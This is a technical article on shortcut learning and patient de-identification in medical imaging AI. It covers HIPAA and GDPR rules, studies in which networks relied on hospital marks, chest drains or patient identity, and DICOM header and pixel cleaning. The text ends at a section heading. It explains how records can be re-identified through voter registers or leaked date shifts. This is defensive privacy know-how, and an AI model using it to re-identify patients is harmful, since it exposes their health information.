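# Patient identifiers and protected attributes as shortcuts in clinical prediction models

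## Identifiers, protected attributes and shortcuts in clinical data

Clinical prediction models are programs that use a patient's scans, notes or test results to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will develop one. Most models that analyze scans are neural networks, which developers fit to thousands of past cases with known diagnoses. Those cases come from hospital records, which also contain names and dates, signs of race, sex, age and insurance, and traces of the hospital, the machine and the treatment. A model can base its predictions on any of this information, and anyone who receives the data may also be able to use it to identify the patient. These two problems need different remedies, and whoever prepares the data has to deal with both.

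### One X-ray and its report

A hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old Black woman with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes), comes to an emergency department short of breath. Air has leaked into the space around her right lung, partly collapsing it (a pneumothorax). A doctor puts a drain through her chest wall to let the air out. A technician then takes an X-ray, which is later used to train a model.

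The hospital stores the X-ray as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, which contains a header of data fields and the pixels. The header holds her name, birth date and record number, the date of the examination, and technical details such as the scanner's maker and the voltage of the X-ray tube. The machine has also written her surname and record number into the pixels in one corner of the image. This burned-in text remains when someone deletes the header. The technician placed a metal letter R near her shoulder to mark her right side, and this marker may look different at another hospital. The brightness and sharpness of the image depend partly on the scanner and its software. Her ribs, heart and breast tissue give some indication of her age and sex. The drain shows up as a pale line.

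The written report repeats her name and the date, and mentions the daughter who brought her in. Removing these details still leaves the clinician's wording. "Drain in good position" means a doctor had already diagnosed the pneumothorax, and a remark about missed appointments may be more common in the notes of poorer patients.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US law on medical privacy, uses the term *protected health information* (PHI) for health information tied to an identifiable person. A medical report that joins a patient's name to a diagnosis is PHI. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) that a name in a phone book is not PHI, because the listing contains nothing about the person's health.

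An *identifier*, such as a patient's name, record number or exact X-ray date, points to one person. A *quasi-identifier* does not identify anyone on its own but can in combination with others. Age, sex and postcode (ZIP code in the US) are quasi-identifiers, and the more precise they are, the fewer people they match. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents. With the full birth date and all five digits, the figure is over 50%.

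A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Medicaid coverage is not itself a protected attribute, though researchers often treat insurance type as a proxy for one. A protected attribute can also be a quasi-identifier. Age, for example, can help someone identify a patient, and researchers also use it to check whether a model treats older patients worse.

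The remaining terms concern the model. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere. Her drain is a shortcut because it occurs with pneumothorax as a treatment for it. The network turns her X-ray into a long list of numbers, its internal features, and computes its prediction from them. These features *encode* her sex if a small classifier trained on them (a *probe*) can predict it. The model *relies* on a feature of the X-ray if changing that feature changes the model's output. For example, it relies on the drain if the pneumothorax score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when a researcher paints out the drain and leaves the collapsed lung as it was.

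Researchers usually report how well a score separates two groups as the *AUC*, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one:

AUC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative)

Suppose two patients with pneumothorax score 0.8 and 0.4, and three patients without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who has pneumothorax with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with pneumothorax scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUC of a probe for sex is calculated the same way, with "female" in place of "has pneumothorax".

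### The two HIPAA routes to de-identification

De-identification means removing or replacing identifiers so that others can use the data without the patient's name. Once a hospital has done this to the standard in HIPAA's Privacy Rule, the rule no longer restricts what the hospital does with the data. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), gives two ways to meet the standard.

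Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital removes eighteen categories of information about the patient and about her relatives, employers and household members.

| Group | The eighteen categories |
|---|---|
| The person | Names; full-face photographs and similar images; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints |
| Place and time | Places smaller than a state; dates more exact than the year, and ages over 89 |
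| Contact and online details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; web addresses; IP addresses |
| Numbers issued to the person | Social Security; medical record; health plan beneficiary; account; certificate or licence |
| Numbers on objects | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers |
| Everything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

Two of these have exceptions. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people, and the hospital may group the oldest patients as "90 or older". So our patient's age of 58 can stay, but the hospital can keep only the year of her X-ray. The list is broader than "identifier" in the sense above because it includes ZIP codes, which are quasi-identifiers.

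Besides removing the listed identifiers, the hospital must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. If her report described her as the serving mayor of a named party, and the hospital knew it, Safe Harbor would not apply. The hospital may keep a code that links back to her record if it does not derive the code from information about her or disclose how the code works. It could use a random study number, for example, but not a scrambled birth date.

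Expert Determination replaces the checklist with a judgement of risk. A person with suitable statistical training must find only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or together with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can get. A record can be linked to a name only if it is distinctive, another source attaches names to the same details, and there is a way to match the two. A blood glucose reading is little help in identifying a patient, since it changes from day to day and rarely appears beside a name outside health care. A birth date is more useful because it never changes and appears in public registers. The price of a register also affects the risk. When HHS wrote the guidance, voter lists were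 free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same file could be riskier to share in North Carolina.

Data that pass by either route keep some risk of identification, which HHS describes as very small but "not zero".

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers personal data, which it defines as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, without giving a checklist. It puts health data and data revealing racial or ethnic origin under stricter rules. Data are *pseudonymised* when no one can attribute them to a person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and under safeguards. If the hospital replaces our patient's name with a study number and locks the list linking the two in another office, her file is pseudonymised but is still personal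 data for the hospital. The GDPR does not apply to *anonymous* data, which relate to no identified or identifiable person.

The harder case is a research institute that receives the coded file without the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) is relevant, although the dispute was about a failed bank. An EU agency had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data in every case and for every person, because the coding may in practice prevent others from identifying anyone. The agency still had to tell the shareholders and creditors where their comments would go, because the data were personal data for the agency from the start.

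The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied this reasoning to hospitals in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. When a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an institute that decides for itself how to use them, whether the data are personal depends on the means of identification that the institute is reasonably likely to use. If the recipient only processes the data on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's own means count, and the data stay personal. For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. A contractual promise not to identify anyone can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition.

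This definition could still change. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

The European test resembles Expert Determination more than Safe Harbor, because the European test and Expert Determination both depend on what a particular recipient could do. A file that passes the US Safe Harbor checklist may therefore still be personal data in Europe if a combination of the remaining details singles someone out.

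### Why a network takes shortcuts

The eighteen categories of identifiers do not include race, sex, insurance type, the presence of a chest drain or the image contrast of a particular scanner. A hospital can therefore follow the privacy rules exactly and still give a developer a dataset that contains many shortcuts.

The reason a network picks them up lies in the training procedure. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average error on past cases as small as possible:

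L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ is its correct label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's prediction, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves further from the label. No term in the formula depends on why a feature is correlated with the label, so the network can learn to use any feature that lowers the error, and features that are easy to detect lower it sooner.

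*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes an extreme case in which two makers' scanners produce visibly different images, and in the training data one maker's images all show disease while the other's are all normal. A network that has only learned to tell the scanners apart classifies every training case correctly. On new data where each maker accounts for half of the diseased and half of the healthy patients, its accuracy is 50%.

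Kooi also imagines a training set in which 80% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain. If we also assume that 5% of the other X-rays show one for unrelated reasons, and that the two groups are the same size, the rule "drain means pneumothorax" is right 87.5% of the time without using any information about the lung. The same rule would miss our patient's collapsed lung on arrival, before anyone had treated her, when a warning would have been most useful. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites earlier work in which real pneumothorax classifiers did worse on images without drains.

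Shortcuts get into the data by several causal paths. A drain appears in an image because of the disease. The look of a scanner's images can correlate with disease because of a confounder, the hospital, which determines both the machine and the mix of patients. A cancer centre has more patients with tumours than a community hospital does, and its images may also look different. A network can use demographic features to predict a disease that is more common in one group than in another. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists documented examples of each, including the ink that dermatologists draw around suspicious moles. A network can also use visual cues that a person would not notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes classifiers of Alzheimer's disease that exploited sex and race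 in brain scans where the underlying cues were not visually interpretable.

A model can legitimately use some attributes, such as age, which raises the risk of many diseases and which a doctor would also consider. An attribute becomes a shortcut when its link with the label comes from how the hospital collected its data, so that the link weakens or reverses elsewhere. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice, and a good test score does not help. X-rays of held-out patients from the same hospital contain the same chest drains and scanner traces, so the AUC stays high even if the model relies on them.

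### Four questions

Anyone deciding whether such data or such a model is fit for release therefore needs to answer four questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Is an identifier still present? | A search of the header, the pixels and the text |
| Can an attribute be inferred? | A classifier or probe trained to predict the attribute |
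| Does the prediction depend on it? | A change to the attribute or mark, with the disease held constant |
| Can the patient be traced? | An attempt to link the record to a named person |

Identifiers, protected attributes and shortcuts are different things, though they are easily confused. Suppose the hospital deletes the header of our patient's X-ray but overlooks the record number in the corner. The image still contains an identifier, but if the hospital issues its numbers in order of registration, the number gives no clue to her race or sex. Only someone with access to the hospital's index could trace it to her.

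An attribute that researchers can infer from a scan may play no part in the diagnosis. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that two kinds of network could classify race and sex from brain scans with high accuracy across several datasets. Whether a classifier of Alzheimer's disease used that information depended on its training set, where an imbalance between groups could produce the shortcut. The researchers wanted more Black subjects before drawing firmer conclusions about race.

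A model can depend on a feature that does not identify any patient, such as the small measuring crosses (calipers) that operators add to ultrasound images. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline organs in 3,775 ultrasound images from pregnancy screening, many of which contained calipers and text. When the team digitally erased these marks from the test images, the overlap between the network's outlines and a doctor's fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the fetal head, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The erasing itself might have disturbed the images, but video recordings also suggested that the network relied on the marks, because its outlines shifted while an operator was adding them to a frozen picture.

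Finally, patients can sometimes be identified even after every name is removed. HHS illustrates this with a table of four invented patients that gives only age, five-digit ZIP code, sex and diagnosis. The table would not meet the Safe Harbor standard, because of the ZIP codes and one patient's age of 91. Matching it against a voter register that lists birth date, ZIP code and sex links three of the four diagnoses to a name. The fourth patient is just as distinctive in the table, but he can't be matched because he is 15 and too young to be on the register.

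## How marks on an image become predictors

A network can use the metal letter R on our patient's X-ray to predict disease, even though the R is unrelated to the condition of her lung. The shape of the R can identify the hospital where she had her X-ray, which predicts the label because some hospitals treat sicker patients than others. The word "portable" printed in a corner can also predict the label within a single hospital, since staff take portable machines to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. Her drain shows what treatment she received, which in turn reveals the diagnosis.

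### Scoring by hospital alone

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans to a dataset. Pneumonia appears in 40% of the scans from A and 5% of those from B. A model uses only the hospital mark, not the lungs, and gives every scan from A a score of 0.40 and every scan from B a score of 0.05.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (score 0.40) | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B (score 0.05) | 50 | 950 |

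The AUC compares each of the 450 scans with pneumonia with each of the 1,550 without it, which makes 697,500 pairs.

- In 400 × 950 = 380,000 pairs, the scan with pneumonia is from A and the other is from B. The model ranks these correctly.
- In 50 × 600 = 30,000 pairs, the scan with pneumonia is from B and the other is from A. The model ranks these wrongly.
- In the remaining 287,500 pairs, both scans are from the same hospital. Their scores tie, so each pair counts as half.

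AUC = (380,000 + 0.5 × 287,500) / 697,500 ≈ 0.75

The model gives every patient at a given hospital the same score, so every pair within hospital A or hospital B is a tie, and the AUC at each is exactly 0.50. A doctor at either hospital would learn nothing from the model, although the pooled AUC could be mistaken for a modest ability to diagnose pneumonia.

### Hospitals and wards in real X-rays

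Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a more extreme case of this in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

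A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has pneumonia and one who doesn't, that the network ranks correctly. At these rates of pneumonia, nearly three-quarters of the pooled pairs match a Mount Sinai patient who has it with an NIH patient who doesn't. A network can rank those pairs by recognising the hospital, so the pooled score is higher than either hospital could expect. In Indiana the AUC was 0.815, though with only 39 positive X-rays the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at one of the two hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so there is no sign that pooling the data made the model worse there.

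To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. This is much stronger evidence that the network relied on the shortcut than the comparison between hospitals, because the researchers made the shortcut more useful and the pooled AUC rose. The fall in Indiana is less certain, again because of the small number of cases.

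A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal letters strongly influenced its predictions, but it could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided the NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the letter would therefore leave plenty of other evidence of where the X-ray came from.

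The same thing happened between departments at Mount Sinai, where a network correctly identified the department for all 5,805 portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The two used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images had inverted brightness and distinctive printed text, which the team noticed only after looking through the images. Pneumonia was more common in the ward X-rays (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model trained on data from just one hospital can still use department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

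Some of the difference between the hospitals may have come from different labelling rules. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive when the radiologist's report explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. A hospital mark can therefore predict both how someone labelled an image and how ill the patient was.

Later work found that images in other collections also carry signs of their source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that identified almost perfectly which of four public chest X-ray datasets an image came from, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Text appears on the example images from all four, but differences in scanners and image processing could also explain the result. The result does not show whether a model's diagnosis depends on the source.

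### Added watermarks and chest drains

Researchers can test more directly whether a model relies on marks by adding marks to the images. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, chose a symbol for each of five chest findings and stamped the symbols on training X-rays. About 81% of the images carried the symbols for the findings the patient had, 9% carried those for the findings the patient did not have, and 10% carried none.

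Palepu and Beam compared two ways of training the same kind of network. The supervised network learned to predict the five labels. The image-text network learned to match each X-ray with its written report, a method called CLIP. They expected this to help because the reports don't mention the symbols. They then trained both networks further on a small set of clean X-rays and tested them on 234 X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford. The figures are average AUCs over the five findings.

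| Test images | Supervised | Image-text |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.814 | 0.804 |
| Symbol on patients with the finding | 0.992 | 0.897 |
| Symbol on patients without it | 0.012 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.012 means that the supervised network ranked nearly every pair of positive and negative images in the wrong order. The image-text network did better but still lost much of its accuracy when the symbols were misleading. Its advantage depended on the extra training with clean images. Before that training, its AUC with misleading symbols was 0.165, compared with 0.001 for the supervised network.

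Before the extra training, the supervised network scored 0.872 on X-rays without symbols, slightly above the 0.866 of an identical network never trained on symbols. A developer who tested it only on X-rays without symbols would have had no reason to suspect that it relied on them. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols were probably more strongly linked to the labels than real marks are.

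Chest drains are a real example. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect pneumothorax on up to 24,000 CheXpert images, then tested them on sets of 300 X-rays with pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the negative images showed a drain. The AUC was 0.85 when all the positive images showed drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. The gap was wider on NIH images, with AUCs of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66. Training on more images raised the scores but did not close the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had earlier reported AUCs of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without on the NIH data.

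These comparisons are weaker evidence than the watermarks because they involve different patients. Patients without a drain may have a smaller pneumothorax that is harder to see, so a network could do worse on them even if it never used the drain. Still, the pattern has appeared across datasets and types of model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Sourget et al., 2026) found it in several CLIP-based models, so learning from reports has not removed the problem. Those models were also poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave did not match how often the disease was present.

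The 2019 review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* lists similar cases from other specialties. Rulers and surgical pen marks raised the predicted risk of skin cancer, and a hip fracture model performed better with information about which scanner was used and whether a doctor had marked the scan "urgent".

Removing such marks from the training images can help when the mark itself is the shortcut. Lin and colleagues, whose ultrasound network relied on calipers and text, trained a second version on images without them. This version's outlines of the fetal head changed less when the operator added the marks to the frozen pictures. Agreement between the outlines before and after was 98.4 out of 100, compared with 89.1 for the original network.

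Reliance is harder to establish by looking inside a network. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a vision transformer, a network with components called attention heads that give some parts of an image more weight than others. One of its 144 heads concentrated on the top left corner, where text often appears, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and 79% of 200 from the NIH. Filling in the corner with surrounding texture shifted the head's attention towards the lungs. Further training on X-rays barely changed the head's focus on the corner.

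When the researchers switched this head off in a trained diagnostic model, however, the diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the X-rays where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads did not change this pattern. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but the result is equally consistent with the model making little use of the text.

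### The patient as a shortcut

A network can also use features that identify an individual patient. Hospitals often X-ray the same person several times, and a phone or wearable sensor may record someone hundreds of times. If some of a person's records go into the training set and others into the test set, a model can match them by a stable feature such as the person's voice or way of walking, even without a name or record number, and repeat the label from training.

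Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people who each walk at a constant speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each provides ten recordings. If the recordings are split at random, a model that has learned the four speeds classifies every test recording correctly. If the training set excludes all ten recordings of the person being tested, the model's accuracy is no better than about 50%. For instance, the slower healthy person's speed is closer to both patients' speeds than to the other healthy person's.

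The team then used real phone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, lying down, walking and climbing up or down stairs. With a random split, the error in recognising the activity was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When the training and test sets contained different people, the error was 27% with data from two people and fell to around 7% when the model was trained on 29 of the 30. The random split lowered the error because the training data included examples of how each test person moved. Identifying the person did not reveal the activity, since everyone had performed all six.

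Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes, and found that 28 split the data by record. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the papers that split by person. The papers dealt with different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure how much of a model's score comes from recognising people. They shuffle the diagnoses between people but give all of one person's records the same new diagnosis. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the disease, so a model can score an AUC above 0.5 only by recognising individuals. They repeat the shuffle many times and compare the results with the score on the true labels.

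One study used voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, each of whom had made at least 100. With the diagnoses shuffled and the recordings split at random between training and test sets, the AUC was typically about 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses was no higher, so there was little or no evidence that the model had learned anything about Parkinson's disease. In a test where people tapped on a phone screen, the true diagnoses gave a better score than the shuffled ones, so the model had also picked up some signs of the disease. The effect of identity shrank as the number of people grew, because people in a larger group are harder to tell apart.

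The remedy is to split by patient, so that all of a person's records stay together in either the training set or the test set. Some researchers object that when a study has few, highly varied patients, a model trained this way misses patterns it needs and the test underestimates its performance. Chaibub Neto and colleagues agree that this can happen but recommend recruiting more patients, since a random split only hides the problem.

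Splitting data by patient requires knowing which records belong to the same person. Zech and colleagues could do this for the NIH and Mount Sinai data, but the Indiana data had no patient identifiers, so they could group only images from the same examination. If a hospital deletes every record number without replacing it, whoever receives the records cannot split them by patient. Giving each patient a random study number, which Safe Harbor permits, avoids this problem.

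Little (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, points out that splitting by patient does not remove other confounding. In the two-hospital example, a new patient from hospital A still has hospital A's mark on her scan, and the pooled AUC is still 0.75. If the model is meant for new hospitals, the test set needs patients from hospitals that are not in the training data.

### Models that take text as well as images

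An ordinary image classifier has to learn from its training data that a printed word goes with a disease. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, may already be able to read the word. If "pneumothorax" is printed on an X-ray, the model could give the right answer by reading it, even if its medical training data never paired the printed word with the disease.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, checked 7,706 multiple-choice medical questions from six sets for text in the images that could reveal the answer. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find images that contained text and compare the text with the answer options. Text was visible in 5,645 of 13,940 images, but a second check identified only 65 high-risk questions, where the text gave away the answer or came close to it. The team judged that it could directly repair 15 of them, and recommends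 removing or redesigning a question when a repair would damage the image. It did not have complete scores from before and after the repairs, so the effect of the visible text on accuracy remains unknown.

The researchers measured the effect of arrows, circles and highlights added to point out the relevant finding. They erased these marks from 200 images, left the rest of each image unchanged, and ran each model ten times on both versions. Without the marks, accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.75 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Some models often mentioned the arrows in their explanations but answered about as well without them.

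The wording of the questions mattered more. The correct option was noticeably the longest in 306 questions, and lengthening a wrong option lowered average accuracy by 6.58 points. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question and 54.0% without the image.

Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy was 26.6% with everything provided and 5.2% without the image. This drop doesn't measure the effect of removing text from images. They selected questions partly for being difficult and for needing the image. The 5.2% accuracy is far below the 20% that guessing gives on one of the source datasets, which suggests that the selection favoured questions models get wrong without the image.

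Models that answer questions about chest X-rays show the same weakness. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) report that a medical model given only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two systems that also received the X-rays. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

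In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the text and the image conflict. They gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal, each with its clinical text, and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal. Accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. When they replaced each X-ray's text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to between 0.17 and 0.34, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18.

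When the researchers kept the text and swapped the X-ray, GPT-5 still gave the answer that matched the text 82% of the time. It scored 0.83 with the text alone and 0.67 with the image alone. Telling it to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference.

The models were better at ignoring unrelated text. When the team added as many as five invented earlier reports, most of them about other parts of the body such as the brain or knee, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. LLaVA 1.5, a smaller open model, dropped from 0.79 to 0.66.

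The models in these experiments received the text separately from the X-ray, so the results do not show how a model would respond to the same words printed on the image. However, they show that a report filed under the wrong patient could reverse a diagnosis the model would otherwise have got right.

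## Finding and removing identifiers in image files

Before the hospital can share our patient's X-ray, it has to remove her name and record number from the header and from the pixels. The header is the easier part, because it consists of labelled fields and a program can look up the one called "Patient's Name". In the pixels, a program has to find the writing in the corner, read it and decide whether it identifies her. The work usually goes in this order:

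1. List the types of file in the collection.
2. Clean the header of each file.
3. Shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount.
4. Find any writing in the pixels.
5. Decide which of it to remove.
6. Overwrite it.
7. Have a person check the result.

Head scans may also need a step that hides the face, because software can reconstruct it from the scan.

### Sorting the files by type

Ultrasound machines routinely print the patient's details on the image, whereas CT scanners normally don't. Screenshots usually contain identifiers too, according to the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (Clunie, Flanders and colleagues, 2023), a set of recommendations funded by the US National Cancer Institute.

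Michie and Doran (2025), in *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem*, describe software at the Institute of Cancer Research in London that reads the file type from the header and rejects ultrasound images and screenshots before it cleans anything. The filter also stops files that hospitals send by mistake. Michie and Doran expect to need another method, because AI tools often save their results as screenshots and researchers increasingly want those results.

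Some file types are more likely than others to contain identifiers and need closer checking. However, Clunie and colleagues advise against checking only those types, since a name can appear in any of them.

### Cleaning the header

The DICOM standard includes a confidentiality profile, which is a long table with an action for each field that could identify someone. The main actions in DICOM (2026), *Security and System Management Profiles*, are these:

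| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Remove the field | Notes on the patient's history |
| Empty it or insert a dummy value | The hospital's number for the examination |
| Replace it with a new code, the same in every file | The code that identifies a scan |
| Rewrite it without the identifying parts | Free-text descriptions, if the user wants to keep them |
| Keep it | Examination dates, if the user needs the real ones |

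New codes have to match across files because the files refer to each other. If a program changes the code of a scan but leaves the old code in the file that outlines the tumour, nobody can tell which scan the outline belongs to. Programs avoid this with a lookup table or a hash, a function that always turns the same input into the same output and is hard to reverse. But a simple hash hides names poorly, because anyone can hash a list of common names and look for a match.

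Scanner makers also add private fields, whose contents can be hard to determine. Deleting all of them is safest, but some PET scanners use them to store values that researchers need to calculate how much tracer the tissue absorbed. Clunie and colleagues recommend keeping only the private fields that a reliable source lists as safe. The 128 bytes before the header can also hold identifying information, so the program should overwrite them.

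The standard warns that following the profile does not guarantee the removal of all identifying information.

### Shifting the dates

Researchers often need to know how many days passed between two scans, even if they don't need the actual dates. A program can preserve the interval by moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. Suppose our patient had X-rays on 10 March and 24 March 2024, and the program moves her dates back by 100 days. The dates become 1 December and 15 December 2023, which are still 14 days apart.

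Each patient's dates need to be shifted by a different number of days, because otherwise one known date would reveal everyone's. In *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge*, Jiang, Xie and Wan (2025) subtracted a different random number of days, between 1 and 365, from the dates of each of 322 patients.

A less obvious risk is that shifting dates in free text can reveal the size of the shift. Suppose a comment in our patient's header mentions the scanner's software version, 20180601. A program that mistakes this for a date changes it to 20180221. Anyone who knows the real version number can work out that the shift was 100 days and recover all her dates. Clunie and colleagues warn of this kind of leak and suggest deleting dates printed on an image instead of shifting them.

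### Finding text in the pixels

The simplest method is to black out a fixed region. Ultrasound machines of the same make and model usually print the patient's name in the same place, so a program can read the make, model and image size from the file's header and cover that rectangle. The program doesn't have to read the text, so the method works even when the print is faint or tiny. However, someone has to define the region for each kind of machine and add new ones when manufacturers change their layouts. The method also misses any name printed outside the defined region.

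*Optical character recognition* (OCR) can find writing anywhere in an image and convert it to text. It has trouble with handwriting and very small print, and it can detect text where there is none. Bufano and Kotter (2025), in *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images*, report that their OCR program worked very well on X-rays and mammograms but misread changes in brightness on CT scans as text.

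A third option is to train a neural network only to locate text, by drawing a box around each line, and use another program to read it. Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection*, prepared 6,000 images with artificial text in many fonts, sizes and positions to train such a locator. It also worked on image types absent from its training data, such as ultrasound. The locator built into EasyOCR, a free text-recognition program, sometimes put the word "Physician" and the physician's name in separate boxes, which made it harder to tell whose name it was.

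A language model can then check whether the text identifies the patient, using the surrounding words and often succeeding despite reading errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, correctly classified "Pationt leutificr 51877" as a patient identifier. The user can also change the definition of an identifier in ordinary language instead of rewriting a program. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (2026) presents a model trained to find text in images that fits whatever definition the user supplies. The disadvantages are cost, slow speed and answers that can vary between runs. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the hospital also has to send the identifiers there to have them removed.

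GPT-4o worked poorly when given the whole image and no other tools. It missed an average of 77 of the 779 images that contained identifiers, and it didn't return the coordinates needed to black out the identifiers.

### Removing all text or only identifying text

Removing all the text in an image complies with the DICOM standard. A program that does this can still fail to detect a name, but it can't mistake a name for harmless text and leave it in. It also removes words such as "portable" that a model could use as a shortcut, along with measurements and labels that researchers may need. Clunie and colleagues point out that measurements printed on an ultrasound image can be useful to a later reader but can also bias them.

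To remove only identifying text, a program can recognise it with a language model or by comparing it with the file's header. Bufano and Kotter saved the names, dates and numbers from the header before cleaning it, then deleted any text printed on the image that scored above 49% for similarity to one of them. The low threshold allows for errors in reading the printed text. The method would miss a relative's name that appears on the image but not in the header.

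To remove text from an image, the program has to change the pixels themselves. A black rectangle stored as a separate layer is not enough, because the recipient's software may not display it. Annotation layers can also contain names, and according to the DICOM standard, removing all of these layers may be more practical than deciding which to keep. Some programs fill the area where the text was with plausible anatomy, as *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) proposes.

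### The MIDI-B challenge

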